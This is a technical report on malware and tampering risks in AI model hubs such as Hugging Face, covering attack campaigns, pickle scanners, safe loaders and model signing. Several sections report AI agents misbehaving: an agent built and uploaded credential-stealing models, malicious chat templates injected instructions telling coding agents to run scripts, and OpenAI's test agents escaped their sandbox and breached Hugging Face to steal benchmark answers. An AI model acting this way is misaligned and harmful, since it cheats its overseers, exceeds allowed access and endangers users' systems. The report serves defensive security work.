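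This was a demonstration, not an attack on real customers. The weakness affects old code most, because a tutorial or company script may keep requesting the same model for years after its author has left. A developer can avoid the problem by requesting an exact version, which Hugging Face identifies by a hash, instead of whatever currently has that name. If a stranger recreates the repository, it will not contain that version and the download will fail.

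### Imitations of Qwen2

Another group of attackers wanted computing power more than passwords. In September 2026, they began uploading what looked like small test versions of Qwen2, an older Alibaba language model. Pluto Security's investigation found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, recounts the findings.

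The attackers targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors. If the user agreed to run the repository's custom loading code, that code installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as part of the operating system and restarted it whenever it stopped. It also removed other attackers' miners. Some versions gave the attackers remote access, and a later one could break out of the container meant to isolate a program from the rest of the server.

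The most downloaded repository, with 28,412 downloads by 28 October, contained no model. Two commercial scanners that Hugging Face uses had checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but did not detect what the Python code would do.

Pluto Security found the first group of repositories because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts after Pluto reported them, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. By 31 October, when Antipov's article came out, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy under another account was still online.

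The 31 repositories were downloaded more than 32,000 times in total, but Pluto Security warns that this is not the number of infected servers. Automated software tests may also have raised the count, as they did for the small Meta model that vLLM downloads.

The attacker's earnings give a better idea of the harm. Pluto Security estimated that the main wallet had received about $5,000 in the cryptocurrency Pearl. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed, so the code clearly did run on someone's servers. The $5,000 does not account for the victims' electricity costs and lost computing time, or for anything the attacker did through remote access.

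### Models published by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published what it called a tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2. The files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's investigation. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

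JFrog learned this because the agent made the mistake of testing the program on its own machine, fourteen seconds after the upload. As designed, the program collected the secrets it found there and sent them to a repository on Hugging Face. The secrets included the agent's task list, a database password and the key it used to pay for GPT-5.4.

Five hours later, the same account, which had been renamed, published a second model that contained code but no weights. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag it. This version searched for settings used by one kind of model-hosting system, so the operator may have had a specific target.

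Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Two contained the malicious models, nine were tests, and two were for storing stolen data. The storage repositories held no data from victims, so JFrog had no evidence that anyone had been tricked by the models.

Within a day, the agent uploaded a model, probed the hub with nine test repositories and produced a version that passed the scanners. If agents make such attacks easy, hubs will need to remove malicious accounts faster than new ones appear. The Qwen2 campaign suggests they already struggle to do this.

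The program also avoided contacting a suspicious server by sending stolen data to Hugging Face. Many companies allow their machines to connect to the hub, and an upload there looks like normal work. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

Other criminals have abused Hugging Face without publishing a fake model. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious JavaScript package whose operator distributed malware from the hub and later stored stolen data in private datasets there. The victims had installed a software package and may never have used an AI model, so no check on models would have protected them.

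### A scan of every public model

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, whereas the reports above each began with a chance find. The scan, published under the name Malspark, took place on 26 November and found five malicious models from two actors. The models had 2,428 downloads in total and were still online.

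All five were GGUF files. One actor, whom Düzgün calls Mir2k, had uploaded two "uncensored" models, which are altered to refuse fewer requests. Each file contained the weights followed by a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. Software that runs GGUF models never reads that part of the file, so the models worked normally and the program did nothing.

The chat templates of both models looked harmless when the models first appeared, but Mir2k changed them on the day of the scan. The new templates instructed the model to begin every answer with a command that, if the user copied and ran it, would extract and start the hidden program.

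The other actor's templates were aimed at coding agents. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a false instruction for the agent to download and run a script. Fogel and colleagues had tested this kind of attack in the laboratory, and Düzgün's report shows that someone has since tried it on a public hub.

Düzgün counted only models with a working malicious purpose and found five in 3.27 million, or about 1.5 per million. Protect AI had flagged 16,977 models by January 2026, when the hub held about 2.1 million, or roughly 8,000 per million. That rate is more than 5,000 times Düzgün's, but Protect AI's flags are automatic warnings.

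The lower figure probably underestimates the total number of malicious models. Düzgün's method detects altered templates and data hidden in GGUF files, so it would miss a model with a backdoor in its weights. The scan also covered only one day, so it missed repositories that had already been removed, some of which may have reached many people. The Qwen2 campaign and the AI agent together accounted for 44 repositories in the preceding three months, but Hugging Face had removed most or all of them before the scan.

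The article's title treats 2,400 downloads as 2,400 victims. Its text explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so at most 2,428 users were affected. The actual number is probably lower, because users of the Mir2k models were at risk only if they ran the command after the template changed.

### The breach of Hugging Face

These attacks all depended on a user choosing the attacker's file. In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face itself, getting in through a dataset.

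Hugging Face's servers automatically process uploaded datasets, for example to show visitors the first few rows. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made one of these servers reveal private files, including passwords for Hugging Face's internal systems. Another dataset then made the servers run the agents' commands. Any user who opens a stranger's file takes the same risk, but Hugging Face's servers opened such files automatically and held credentials for much of the company.

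Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the breach on 16 July. Staff had noticed it when an AI system that sorts security alerts linked several unusual events. They knew that an automated system had carried out thousands of actions, but did not know who was running it or which model it used.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the agents found and escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the program that supplied them with software packages.

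Both companies say the agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. The agents had inferred that the hub might store the benchmark's solutions.

According to a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 of the Hugging Face servers that process datasets, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords for Hugging Face's databases, cloud services and internal messaging. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the research organisation METR counted about 700 agents in the attack.

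According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, until the company cut off their access on 13 July. The first alert that led to OpenAI's own discovery of the breach came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced it, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

The agents also attacked OpenAI's supply chain. They tampered with an internal store of software so that a request for a trusted program would return their substitute. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems ran the substitute. The attack resembles the reuse of an abandoned account name, because in both cases a request for the correct name returns the attacker's content.

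### Whether any public files changed

The main risk to most users was that the agents had altered models or datasets that people download. In its first statement, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and that its published software was clean.

The company followed this on 27 July with a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with the benchmark. None of the later accounts describes a change to anyone's model weights.

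However, the agents could and did write to the hub. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent found access tokens for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. An access token works like a password for a program, and these tokens let their holder change the users' repositories. The agents shared the tokens with one another and used exposed credentials during the attack.

They also passed commands and results through one public dataset and stored an encrypted copy of a private file in another. The report does not identify the owner of the second dataset. In May, agents had used an exposed token to add a file to a repository linked to a user's account. OpenAI believes that episode was unrelated.

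Some stolen material was therefore public for a time. *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, describes two public repositories where the agents stored 544 files in less than nine hours. The investigators could still retrieve 510 of them, including stolen files that were largely intact. HiddenLayer needed no special access to get the files it analysed, which the agents had left on the hub.

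The agents changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and triggered an automated test of the change, but the change never became part of the company's released software. Dubach cautions that finding no unauthorised change in the released software does not show that nobody could have made one.

The evidence suggests that the agents did not alter models on the hub. They wanted test answers and had no reason to change weights, and Hugging Face could compare about 17,600 recovered actions with its own records. But this conclusion depends heavily on Hugging Face's investigation of itself. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied how the agents behaved but did not audit the hub's files. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July.

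Users had few ways to check for tampering themselves. Hugging Face advised them to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. That review would help a publisher notice an unfamiliar change, but someone who only downloads models has no such record. They could have compared a new download with a hash saved before July, or checked a signature made with a key that the publisher kept off the hub. Either would be stronger evidence than a hash displayed on the breached hub.

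The hub is the weak point of a supply chain that people call decentralised. An attacker who controlled its systems could alter the work of many publishers at once, and most users would have no independent reference to check it against.

The breach also gave supporters of open models an argument. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI services, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, which also meant it did not have to send the stolen passwords to another company. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has a reason to stress this, but the filters did delay its investigation.

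### Which checks would have stopped the attacks

The attacks need different defences, and some would have passed the most commonly recommended check. In the table, a signature check means the user accepts only files signed by the expected maker.

| Attack | Check the publisher's name | Scan the files | Check the signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models found by ReversingLabs | Little help, since they imitated nobody | Missed them until the scanner changed | No expected maker to check against |
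| False Privacy Filter | Would have stopped it | Possible if the scan covered the script | Would have stopped it |
| Imitations of Qwen2 | Would have stopped them | Missed them | Would have stopped them |
| AI agent's models | A new account was a warning sign | Missed the second model | Little help, since anyone may publish a tuned model |
| GGUF models found by Malspark | Little help, for the same reason | Would work if the scan covered the template and the whole file | Little help |
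| Reused account name | Would fail, since the name is right | Depends on the replacement file | Would stop it |
| Breach of Hugging Face | No help | No help to users | Could reveal altered files but not prevent the breach |

Checking the account name is free and works well against impersonation. A signature would also have stopped the two impersonations, but only for users who required one, and they would probably have checked the name anyway. Signatures are most useful when a malicious file appears under the correct account name, which could happen if someone reuses that name, steals a publisher's token or breaks into the hub. None of the reports here describes a criminal replacing a popular model's weights this way, though the July breach makes it seem more plausible.

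Refusing to run a stranger's code would have stopped more of these attacks than any single measure in the table's columns. The false Privacy Filter, the Qwen2 imitations and the agent's second model all depended on a user running scripts from the repository. A user who needs such code can read it first and then request that exact version, so the publisher cannot replace it later.

Effective defence against the breach had to come from Hugging Face. The company has fixed the two flaws in its dataset processing and rebuilt the affected machines. Users cannot inspect those repairs, but they can keep their access tokens out of public files. The 14 tokens the agents found were in a dataset that anyone could download.

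## Tests of file scanners and safe loading

Most of the reported attacks on hubs required someone to run a stranger's code. A user has to run a setup script as a separate step, but loading a model from a pickle file is enough to run code inside it.

### How a pickle file runs code

A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for a small interpreter inside Python. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the interpreter uses a stack, a pile of values that each instruction can add to or take from. Some instructions put a number or text on the stack. Others import a function by name, or take a function and its inputs off the stack, call the function and put the result back. The value on top at the end becomes the loaded model.

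Legitimate models need pickle to call functions when they are loaded. For example, a library may have its own function for reading weights. When someone saves a model, the library writes that function's name and inputs into the pickle. When someone else loads the model, the pickle interpreter imports the function and calls it. But the interpreter has no rule about which functions belong in a model, so it will do the same with any other function Python can import, including one that runs system commands.

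Security researchers have warned about pickle for more than a decade, but developers still use it because it can store almost any Python object and because PyTorch, the most popular framework for building models, relies on it.

### A shared collection of test files

Kellas and colleagues collected 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones to test defences against such files. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, 2026) and Ali and Case (*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, 2026) later tested their own tools on the same collection. Digregorio and colleagues changed the collection slightly, so one row of the table has different totals.

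| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | List of forbidden functions | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| PickleScan | Mainly a list of forbidden functions | 5 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | List of permitted functions | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 |
| PickleBall | Permitted functions for each library | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 |
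| MOAT | Watches the model for unexpected actions | 21 of 80 | 0 of 254 |
| ModelShield | Watches the model for harmful actions | 37 of 84 | 0 of 252 |

Of the 84 malicious models, two earlier scanners had found 82 on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues built the other two. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a scanner would catch attacks that nobody has noticed yet. At least one label also seems to be wrong, since both later teams examined a text classifier labeled malicious and found nothing harmful in it.

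### Forbidden and permitted functions

The simplest scanners read a pickle's instructions without running them and look for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Hugging Face uses one such scanner, PickleScan. These scanners are fast, and most harmless models pass, but nobody can list every function an attacker might misuse. Five of the nine malicious models that ModelScan missed used functions not on its list. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 also found ways to get malicious files past current scanners.

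A longer list would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms, because harmless models use some of the same functions as malicious ones. For example, the popular YOLO image-recognition models use `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name, to rebuild one of their components.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, looked at Hugging Face's scan results for 8,859 pickle files in recent, popular repositories. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of them "unsafe", but the researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found them harmless. Most were versions of YOLO. Another 2,998 files had the label "caution", so about a third of the files carried a warning. Users who see that many warnings will probably learn to ignore them.

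PyTorch's restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, refuses to load any file that uses functions outside a short list of permitted ones. It blocked every malicious model in the shared collection, but also 95 harmless ones. All 95 came from four libraries that build models from custom components. Every model from the other twelve libraries loaded normally.

The problem is smaller on the hub as a whole. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 (15.4%) had at least one model the restricted loader would reject. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in one month.

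Developers have a reason to switch off a safe loader when it refuses their library's models. The developers of flair, a text-analysis library, did this so that their models would still load. People who use one flair model with more than a million downloads therefore depend on Hugging Face's scanner, which marks some of the model's functions as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues established that the model was harmless by reading its instructions and then the library's source code, which few users would do for every download.

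A scanner's score can depend heavily on the test. Digregorio and colleagues reported that Fickling, which permits only a very short list of functions, missed none of the malicious models in the shared collection, while Ali and Case reported that it missed 82. The two teams used different versions of Fickling, and in Ali and Case's test it could not read the archives in which PyTorch stores pickles.

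### Rules for each library

Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to give each library its own list of permitted functions. The program reads the library's source code, starting with the definition of the model, and records every type of part the model can contain, including parts within other parts. It also records which functions the library calls to rebuild them. A malicious command has no role in building the model, so it should not appear on the list.

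PickleBall keeps separate lists of what a file may import and what it may call. For the flair library, the import list has 1,186 entries and the call list has 62. If a file refers to something that isn't on the lists, PickleBall replaces it with an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the model uses the placeholder. This lets a model load even if it contains training records it no longer needs.

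PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models, while PyTorch's restricted loader loaded 157. PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 flair models, all of which the restricted loader refused, but only 15 of the 51 models from the newest YOLO version. The same part has different names in many YOLO files, and PickleBall recognised only one of the names. PickleBall took about 14 seconds to write the rules for a library, and enforcing them slowed loading by less than 2% in a typical case.

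The researchers had to edit some libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. They also warned that an attacker might be able to do harm by combining permitted functions, though they knew of no such attack.

Qin and colleagues' tool, DITTO, checks both which functions a model uses and how it uses them. It works through the pickle's instructions, recording the risky steps without running them. It then discards the routine steps and uses a language model to classify whether the rest look like an attempt to rebuild a model or to attack the user. For example, looking up part of a YOLO model with `getattr` is harmless, but passing a system command to a function that runs it is not.

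In tests on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO missed none of the malicious ones and raised false alarms on an average of 0.7% of the harmless ones. Of the harmless models each existing scanner could read, ModelScan raised false alarms on 4.9%, PickleScan on 28.7% and Fickling on 99.5%. However, 715 of the 1,051 test files came from the researchers' own study of where existing scanners fail, so the comparison was likely to favour the new tool.

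DITTO's results also depend on the language model it uses. The main tests used a DeepSeek model. With OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano instead, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, but it made no mistakes with a small Gemini model. In 7 of the 20 false alarms from the main tests, the DeepSeek model described the file's behaviour as harmless but then labelled the file malicious. Users should therefore read DITTO's explanation as well as its verdict.

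### The move away from pickle

Publishers can avoid the risk of a model file running malicious code by using a format such as safetensors, which contains no instructions to run. Measured adoption of such formats depends on whether one counts models or downloads.

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. More than half (55.1%) contained no pickle files, but the repositories with pickle files together had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, far more than those with only safetensors or only GGUF files.

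Much of the difference comes from popular repositories that offer the same model in both formats. These had 1.7 billion downloads a month, so most people who downloaded from a repository with a pickle file could have used safetensors. The download figures don't show which copy their software loaded. Repositories with only pickle files still had more than 400 million downloads a month, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models came only in that format.

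Newer models use pickle much less. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in only 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The rest used safetensors, GGUF or other formats. The 9.3% figure leaves out all the older models that people still download, so it doesn't mean that pickle's share of the hub fell from 44.9% to 9.3% in a year.

### Features that promise safety

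Safetensors is safe to load partly because it stores little beyond a model's weights, so the user's software must get the model's design from somewhere else. Formats that store the whole model must also describe its design, which makes them harder to secure.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested two products presented as both convenient and safe: the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular framework, and Skops, a library for storing simpler models securely. Both describe models in JSON, a text format that cannot run anything by itself. But the loading software turns the text into Python objects, and it can build harmful ones if it does not check the text carefully.

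The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, three in each product, that all let a malicious model run code of the attacker's choice. The developers have since fixed them, though many people still use old versions of Keras. Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer considered safe mode a reliable security boundary, and wrote that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

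The researchers also checked whether Hugging Face would catch models that exploited these flaws. With the company's permission, they uploaded one model for each of the six flaws, several weeks after the flaws had become public. The hub labelled three "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and gave the sixth no label because one scan did not finish. None of the hub's scanners supported the format of the two "Safe" files, so the label meant only that no scanner had reported a problem. The hub also labelled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a small custom function.

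Names like "safe mode" affect how safe people think a model is. The same researchers surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them the study was about security. On a scale of 1 to 10, their average comfort with loading a stranger's Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 when safe mode was on. The number who worried that the model might run harmful code fell from 44 to 8.

PyTorch's restricted "weights only" loader raised participants' average comfort from 5.9 to only 7.0, even though it had blocked every malicious model in the shared collection. Some participants may have been uneasy because they had to get the code for the model's design separately. Almost three-quarters also said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners. The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and personal contacts, so the exact percentages may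 not apply to developers in general.

### Custom loading code

A model with an unusual design often comes with its own Python code, even when its weights are in safetensors. Siddiq and colleagues used platform tags and file names to search five platforms for repositories that rely on such code. They found 36,697 on Hugging Face, or 1.74% of its 2,107,935 repositories. The share on ModelScope was higher, at 4.65%, but Hugging Face is so much larger that it had more than eleven times as many of these repositories as ModelScope.

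The researchers checked the code for security weaknesses with three programs. They first narrowed 128,487 files to the 67,009 that could run while a model loads. One program, Bandit, found at least one weakness in 7.7% of Hugging Face's repositories with custom code.

Most of the warnings were minor. About 78% of Bandit's warnings for Hugging Face concerned `assert` statements, which stop a program if a condition is false. Python has a setting that skips these statements, so they are unreliable as security checks. In model code, they usually check something like whether two lists of numbers are the same length. The most common high-severity warning appeared only 56 times among roughly 95,000 warnings.

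The results from another program, CodeQL, were equally lopsided. More than 98% of its alerts for Hugging Face were about comparisons whose timing could reveal a secret, such as a password. Some of these alerts may have arisen because language-model code has many variables called "token", a word that often means a secret in other software.

The third program, Semgrep, found more serious weaknesses in 4.6% of the repositories. These mostly involved unsafe ways of loading data, including pickle. An attacker who supplies the data could exploit such code, but the code is not evidence that the model's publisher meant harm.

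Siddiq and colleagues also searched for known patterns of malicious software. On Hugging Face, 83% of the matches were for a type of 3D graphics file, and they found no clear evidence of hidden malware. This is only mildly reassuring, because a careful attacker can write code that matches no known pattern. Scanners built for model files, including several that Hugging Face uses, found nothing in the Python code that runs during loading. These scanners mainly inspect saved models, which helps explain why they missed the fake Qwen2 models.

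The five platforms offered very different protections when Siddiq and colleagues compared them in October 2025.

| Platform | Who can publish | Automatic malware scans | Warnings about custom code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Anyone, with badges for verified organisations | Several scanners | On the website |
| ModelScope | Anyone | None documented | Only after download |
| OpenCSG | Anyone, under community rules | None documented | None documented |
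| OpenMMLab | Contributors whose work passes a maintainer's review | None documented | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | Anyone | None documented | A prompt that asks whether to trust the repository |

OpenMMLab could review every contribution because it had only 16 repositories, while Hugging Face had more than two million. None of the five platforms isolated custom code from the rest of the user's machine.

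The main safeguard was therefore the user's decision to trust a repository, and many developers misunderstand what that involves. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 online discussions about the setting that controls this. Some developers thought it only let their software read a model's description. Others confused it with choosing a fixed version of the model, which is a separate and useful precaution. Many switched it on because that was the quickest way to get their model to load.

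### Watching a model run

A tool can load the model on an isolated machine and record what the file does, rather than predict it. This works for any format the machine can load, and it can reveal attacks that nobody has seen before.

MOAT, the tool that Digregorio and colleagues tested in 2026, relies on benign models doing very little to the computer they run on. Loading a model from a local file does not obviously require contacting another computer or reading the user's passwords. The researchers ran about 1,600 models to learn what was normal, then listed the expected actions for each framework and stage of use. The longest list had 21 entries. MOAT reports any other action as suspicious. It detected all 31 attacks that the researchers built from known techniques and software flaws, even though none of its rules referred to them.

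Ali and Case's ModelShield instead looks for 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. One pattern is reading a file of login details and then sending a similar amount of data to another computer. ModelShield also gives each model made-up input, because some attacks start only when the model is in use.

In the shared collection, neither tool raised a false alarm, but both missed many malicious files. Ali and Case examined each of ModelShield's 37 misses. Of these files, 23 ran code that did nothing harmful, and 16 of those only printed a message. Nine others needed Windows or software that was not installed, four crashed, and the last was the text classifier with the wrong label.

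Whether the 23 count as failures depends on what the user wants to know. Digregorio and colleagues argue that a file that only prints a message does no damage. They relabelled 18 such files as harmless, along with three others whose suspicious code never ran. MOAT missed 26.2% of the malicious files under the original labels and made no mistakes under the new ones. Their argument makes sense for someone who wants to use a model today. A hub has more reason to want a warning, because a publisher who tests whether a model can print a message may upload something worse next.

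Ali and Case also ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models among the 105,000 from Hugging Face and none on ModelScope or Kaggle. The researchers classed only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One of these gave a stranger control of the user's machine. It had been online for three days and been downloaded 108 times, and none of the hub's scanners had reported it. By 19 August, the researchers had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, including two they classed as real-world malware.

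ModelScan detected only 29% of the first 41 models, and PickleScan detected 56%. The comparison is unfair to both scanners because ModelShield had found all 41 models itself, so it scored 100% by definition. A fairer check covered 10,000 of the models. Four ordinary scanners together found eight that were truly malicious, and ModelShield found five of those eight.

ModelShield typically takes about 12 seconds per model, and one copy can check nearly 5,000 models a day. A hub could run several copies at once. But ModelShield monitors only what a model does during the test, so it may miss an attack that waits for a certain date or input.

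### When most alarms are false

In the same check of 10,000 models, the four ordinary scanners flagged 565, of which 557 were harmless. As with searches for a model's parent, real cases are so rare that even a much more accurate scanner would raise mostly false alarms.

Ali and Case's scan of Hugging Face found 41 malicious models among 105,000. At that rate, a hub with 3 million models would hold about 1,170 malicious ones. A scanner that caught all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of harmless models would also raise about 30,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 27 would be real. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, checking them all would occupy one person full-time for more than two and a half years.

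The general formula is

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{rd}{rd + (1-r)f}$$

where $r$ is the share of models that are malicious, $d$ is the share of those that the scanner detects and $f$ is its false-alarm rate. In the example, $r$ is 0.00039, $d$ is 1 and $f$ is 0.01, which gives just under 4%. If only the two pieces of real-world malware counted as malicious, about one alarm in 530 would be real. For half the alarms to be real at the higher rate, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one harmless model in 2,600.

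Raising no false alarms on 252 harmless models cannot establish such a low rate, since the true rate could still be about 1.2%. The best evidence that a lower rate is possible comes from MOAT. Digregorio and colleagues ran it on 77,974 files from Hugging Face, and it flagged 23, all of which they confirmed by hand to be malicious. If MOAT did equally well elsewhere, it would probably raise no more than about 115 false alarms on 3 million models.

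That result doesn't measure how many malicious files MOAT missed, because the researchers inspected only the files it flagged. They also excluded 10,815 files that needed extra software, and watched the others only while they loaded. Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of tool, since an ordinary scanner can find harmful code that never runs during a test. A hub could scan everything quickly and then run only the flagged models in isolation. This would save a lot of checking, but it would have missed three of the eight malicious models in the sample of 10,000.

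### Clean files with harmful models

All these tools look for code that could harm the user's computer. Kellas and colleagues state that PickleBall does not cover altered weights, and Digregorio and colleagues exclude attacks on a model's predictions from MOAT's scope. A backdoor in the weights works through the model's ordinary arithmetic and needs no extra code. A loan-approval model with a backdoor could therefore approve the wrong applications without doing anything unusual to the computer it runs on. Converting the model from pickle to safetensors would remove any malicious code from the file but leave the backdoor intact.

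## Signatures and repeatable conversion

File scanners look for harmful code, regardless of who published it. A signature lets a user check who signed a model and whether its files have changed since, but not what the files do.

Signing a model takes more care than signing a single program, because a model has many files that must work together. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) warns that if a publisher signed each file separately, users could mix validly signed files that were never meant to go together. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, therefore published a format in which one signature covers all of a model's files.

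### How model signing works

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and a free program carries out the steps:

1. The publisher's computer hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
2. It lists each file's name and hash in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key.
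4. The program saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay the same.
5. After downloading the model, the user runs the program to check the signature on the manifest.
6. The program then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

Red Hat tried this on a small IBM Granite model. The check succeeded on the signed copy and failed after someone deleted the configuration file.

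Publishers can sign files with their own key or a company certificate, but anyone who steals a long-lived key can use it to sign malicious files. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this by using temporary keys. The publisher logs into a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new key to that account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.

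Sigstore also records the signature in a public log from which nobody can remove entries. The log entry lets users verify the model years later, after the certificate has expired. It also lets publishers discover that someone else has signed a model in their name. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the guide to the signing program, advises publishers to monitor the log, since recording a fraudulent signature does not by itself stop an attack.

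The user has to tell the program whose signature to expect, because the people behind the false Privacy Filter could have signed it with their own account, and the signature would have been valid. IBM names the right account, granite.preview@ibm.com, in the instructions on its own website (*Granite trust, safety and security*). A user who copied the account name from a fake model's page would gain nothing from the check.

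### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to a particular key or account signed a particular list of hashes. If the hashes match, the user also knows that the listed files have not changed since then. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

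The signature also doesn't show what happened before signing. CoSAI notes that an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication, and recommends signing it both when training ends and at publication. Sigstore can issue a certificate to an automated process instead of a person, so the training program could sign the weights as soon as it finishes.

Publishers could sign other claims, such as which dataset they used or how the model scored on a test. Users could then detect any later change to the claim, but it might have been false from the start. According to CoSAI, users who catch a publisher lying can stop trusting that publisher's signatures. This works better against a large company with a reputation to protect than against someone who can open a new account.

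A signature may not cover every file. The signing program ignores files related to git, the version-control system that hubs use, and IBM's instructions tell users to skip two such paths. CoSAI wants users to be able to verify only the files they need, such as the safetensors copy of a model that comes in several formats. This saves time, but the user must then make sure the software loads nothing else. A script or adapter from another repository needs its own signature. Arif and colleagues split an attack between two files, and it succeeded when only the weights were signed.

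An attacker can also misuse a genuine signature. Someone who controls a company's model storage could replace the current model with an older version that has a known fault. The older version's signature is still valid, so the user's software has to check the model's name and version as well as the signer.

CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model is true only for users who check the signature themselves and learned the signer's identity from somewhere other than the hub.

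### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue marks them with a badge. One example is a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature proves that the copy came from NVIDIA, but the user has to trust that NVIDIA got it from Meta unaltered.

To verify a model from NVIDIA's catalogue, a user installs the signing program, downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs the check. Users following the instructions download the certificate from NVIDIA's catalogue service, so those who have not saved an earlier copy rely on that service's security.

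Google tested a more automatic approach on Kaggle, its hub for models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which people uploaded models as usual and Kaggle signed each one in the background, using the uploader's Kaggle account as the identity. Kaggle then checked the signature and displayed the result. Publishers didn't have to learn anything new, which should help adoption. But Kaggle both confirmed identities and signed the models, so an intruder who controlled its systems could probably sign a tampered model in any user's name. The false signature would appear in the public log, but the publisher would notice it only by looking for it there.

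Some companies sign their own models on Hugging Face. IBM's *granite 4 bets big on small models* reports that IBM signs every Granite 4.0 model there, and Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced the same for its Command models. Users can check IBM's signatures with the OpenSSF program.

Hugging Face also has an older, optional system for signing individual changes to a repository. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that git controls who can upload a change but not whose name appears on it, so anyone can submit a change to their own repository under the name Elon Musk. A publisher can register a public key with Hugging Face and sign each change with the matching private key, and the hub then shows a "Verified" badge. Users who rely on the badge are trusting the hub's check, and an attacker who took over the publisher's account could perhaps register a new key.

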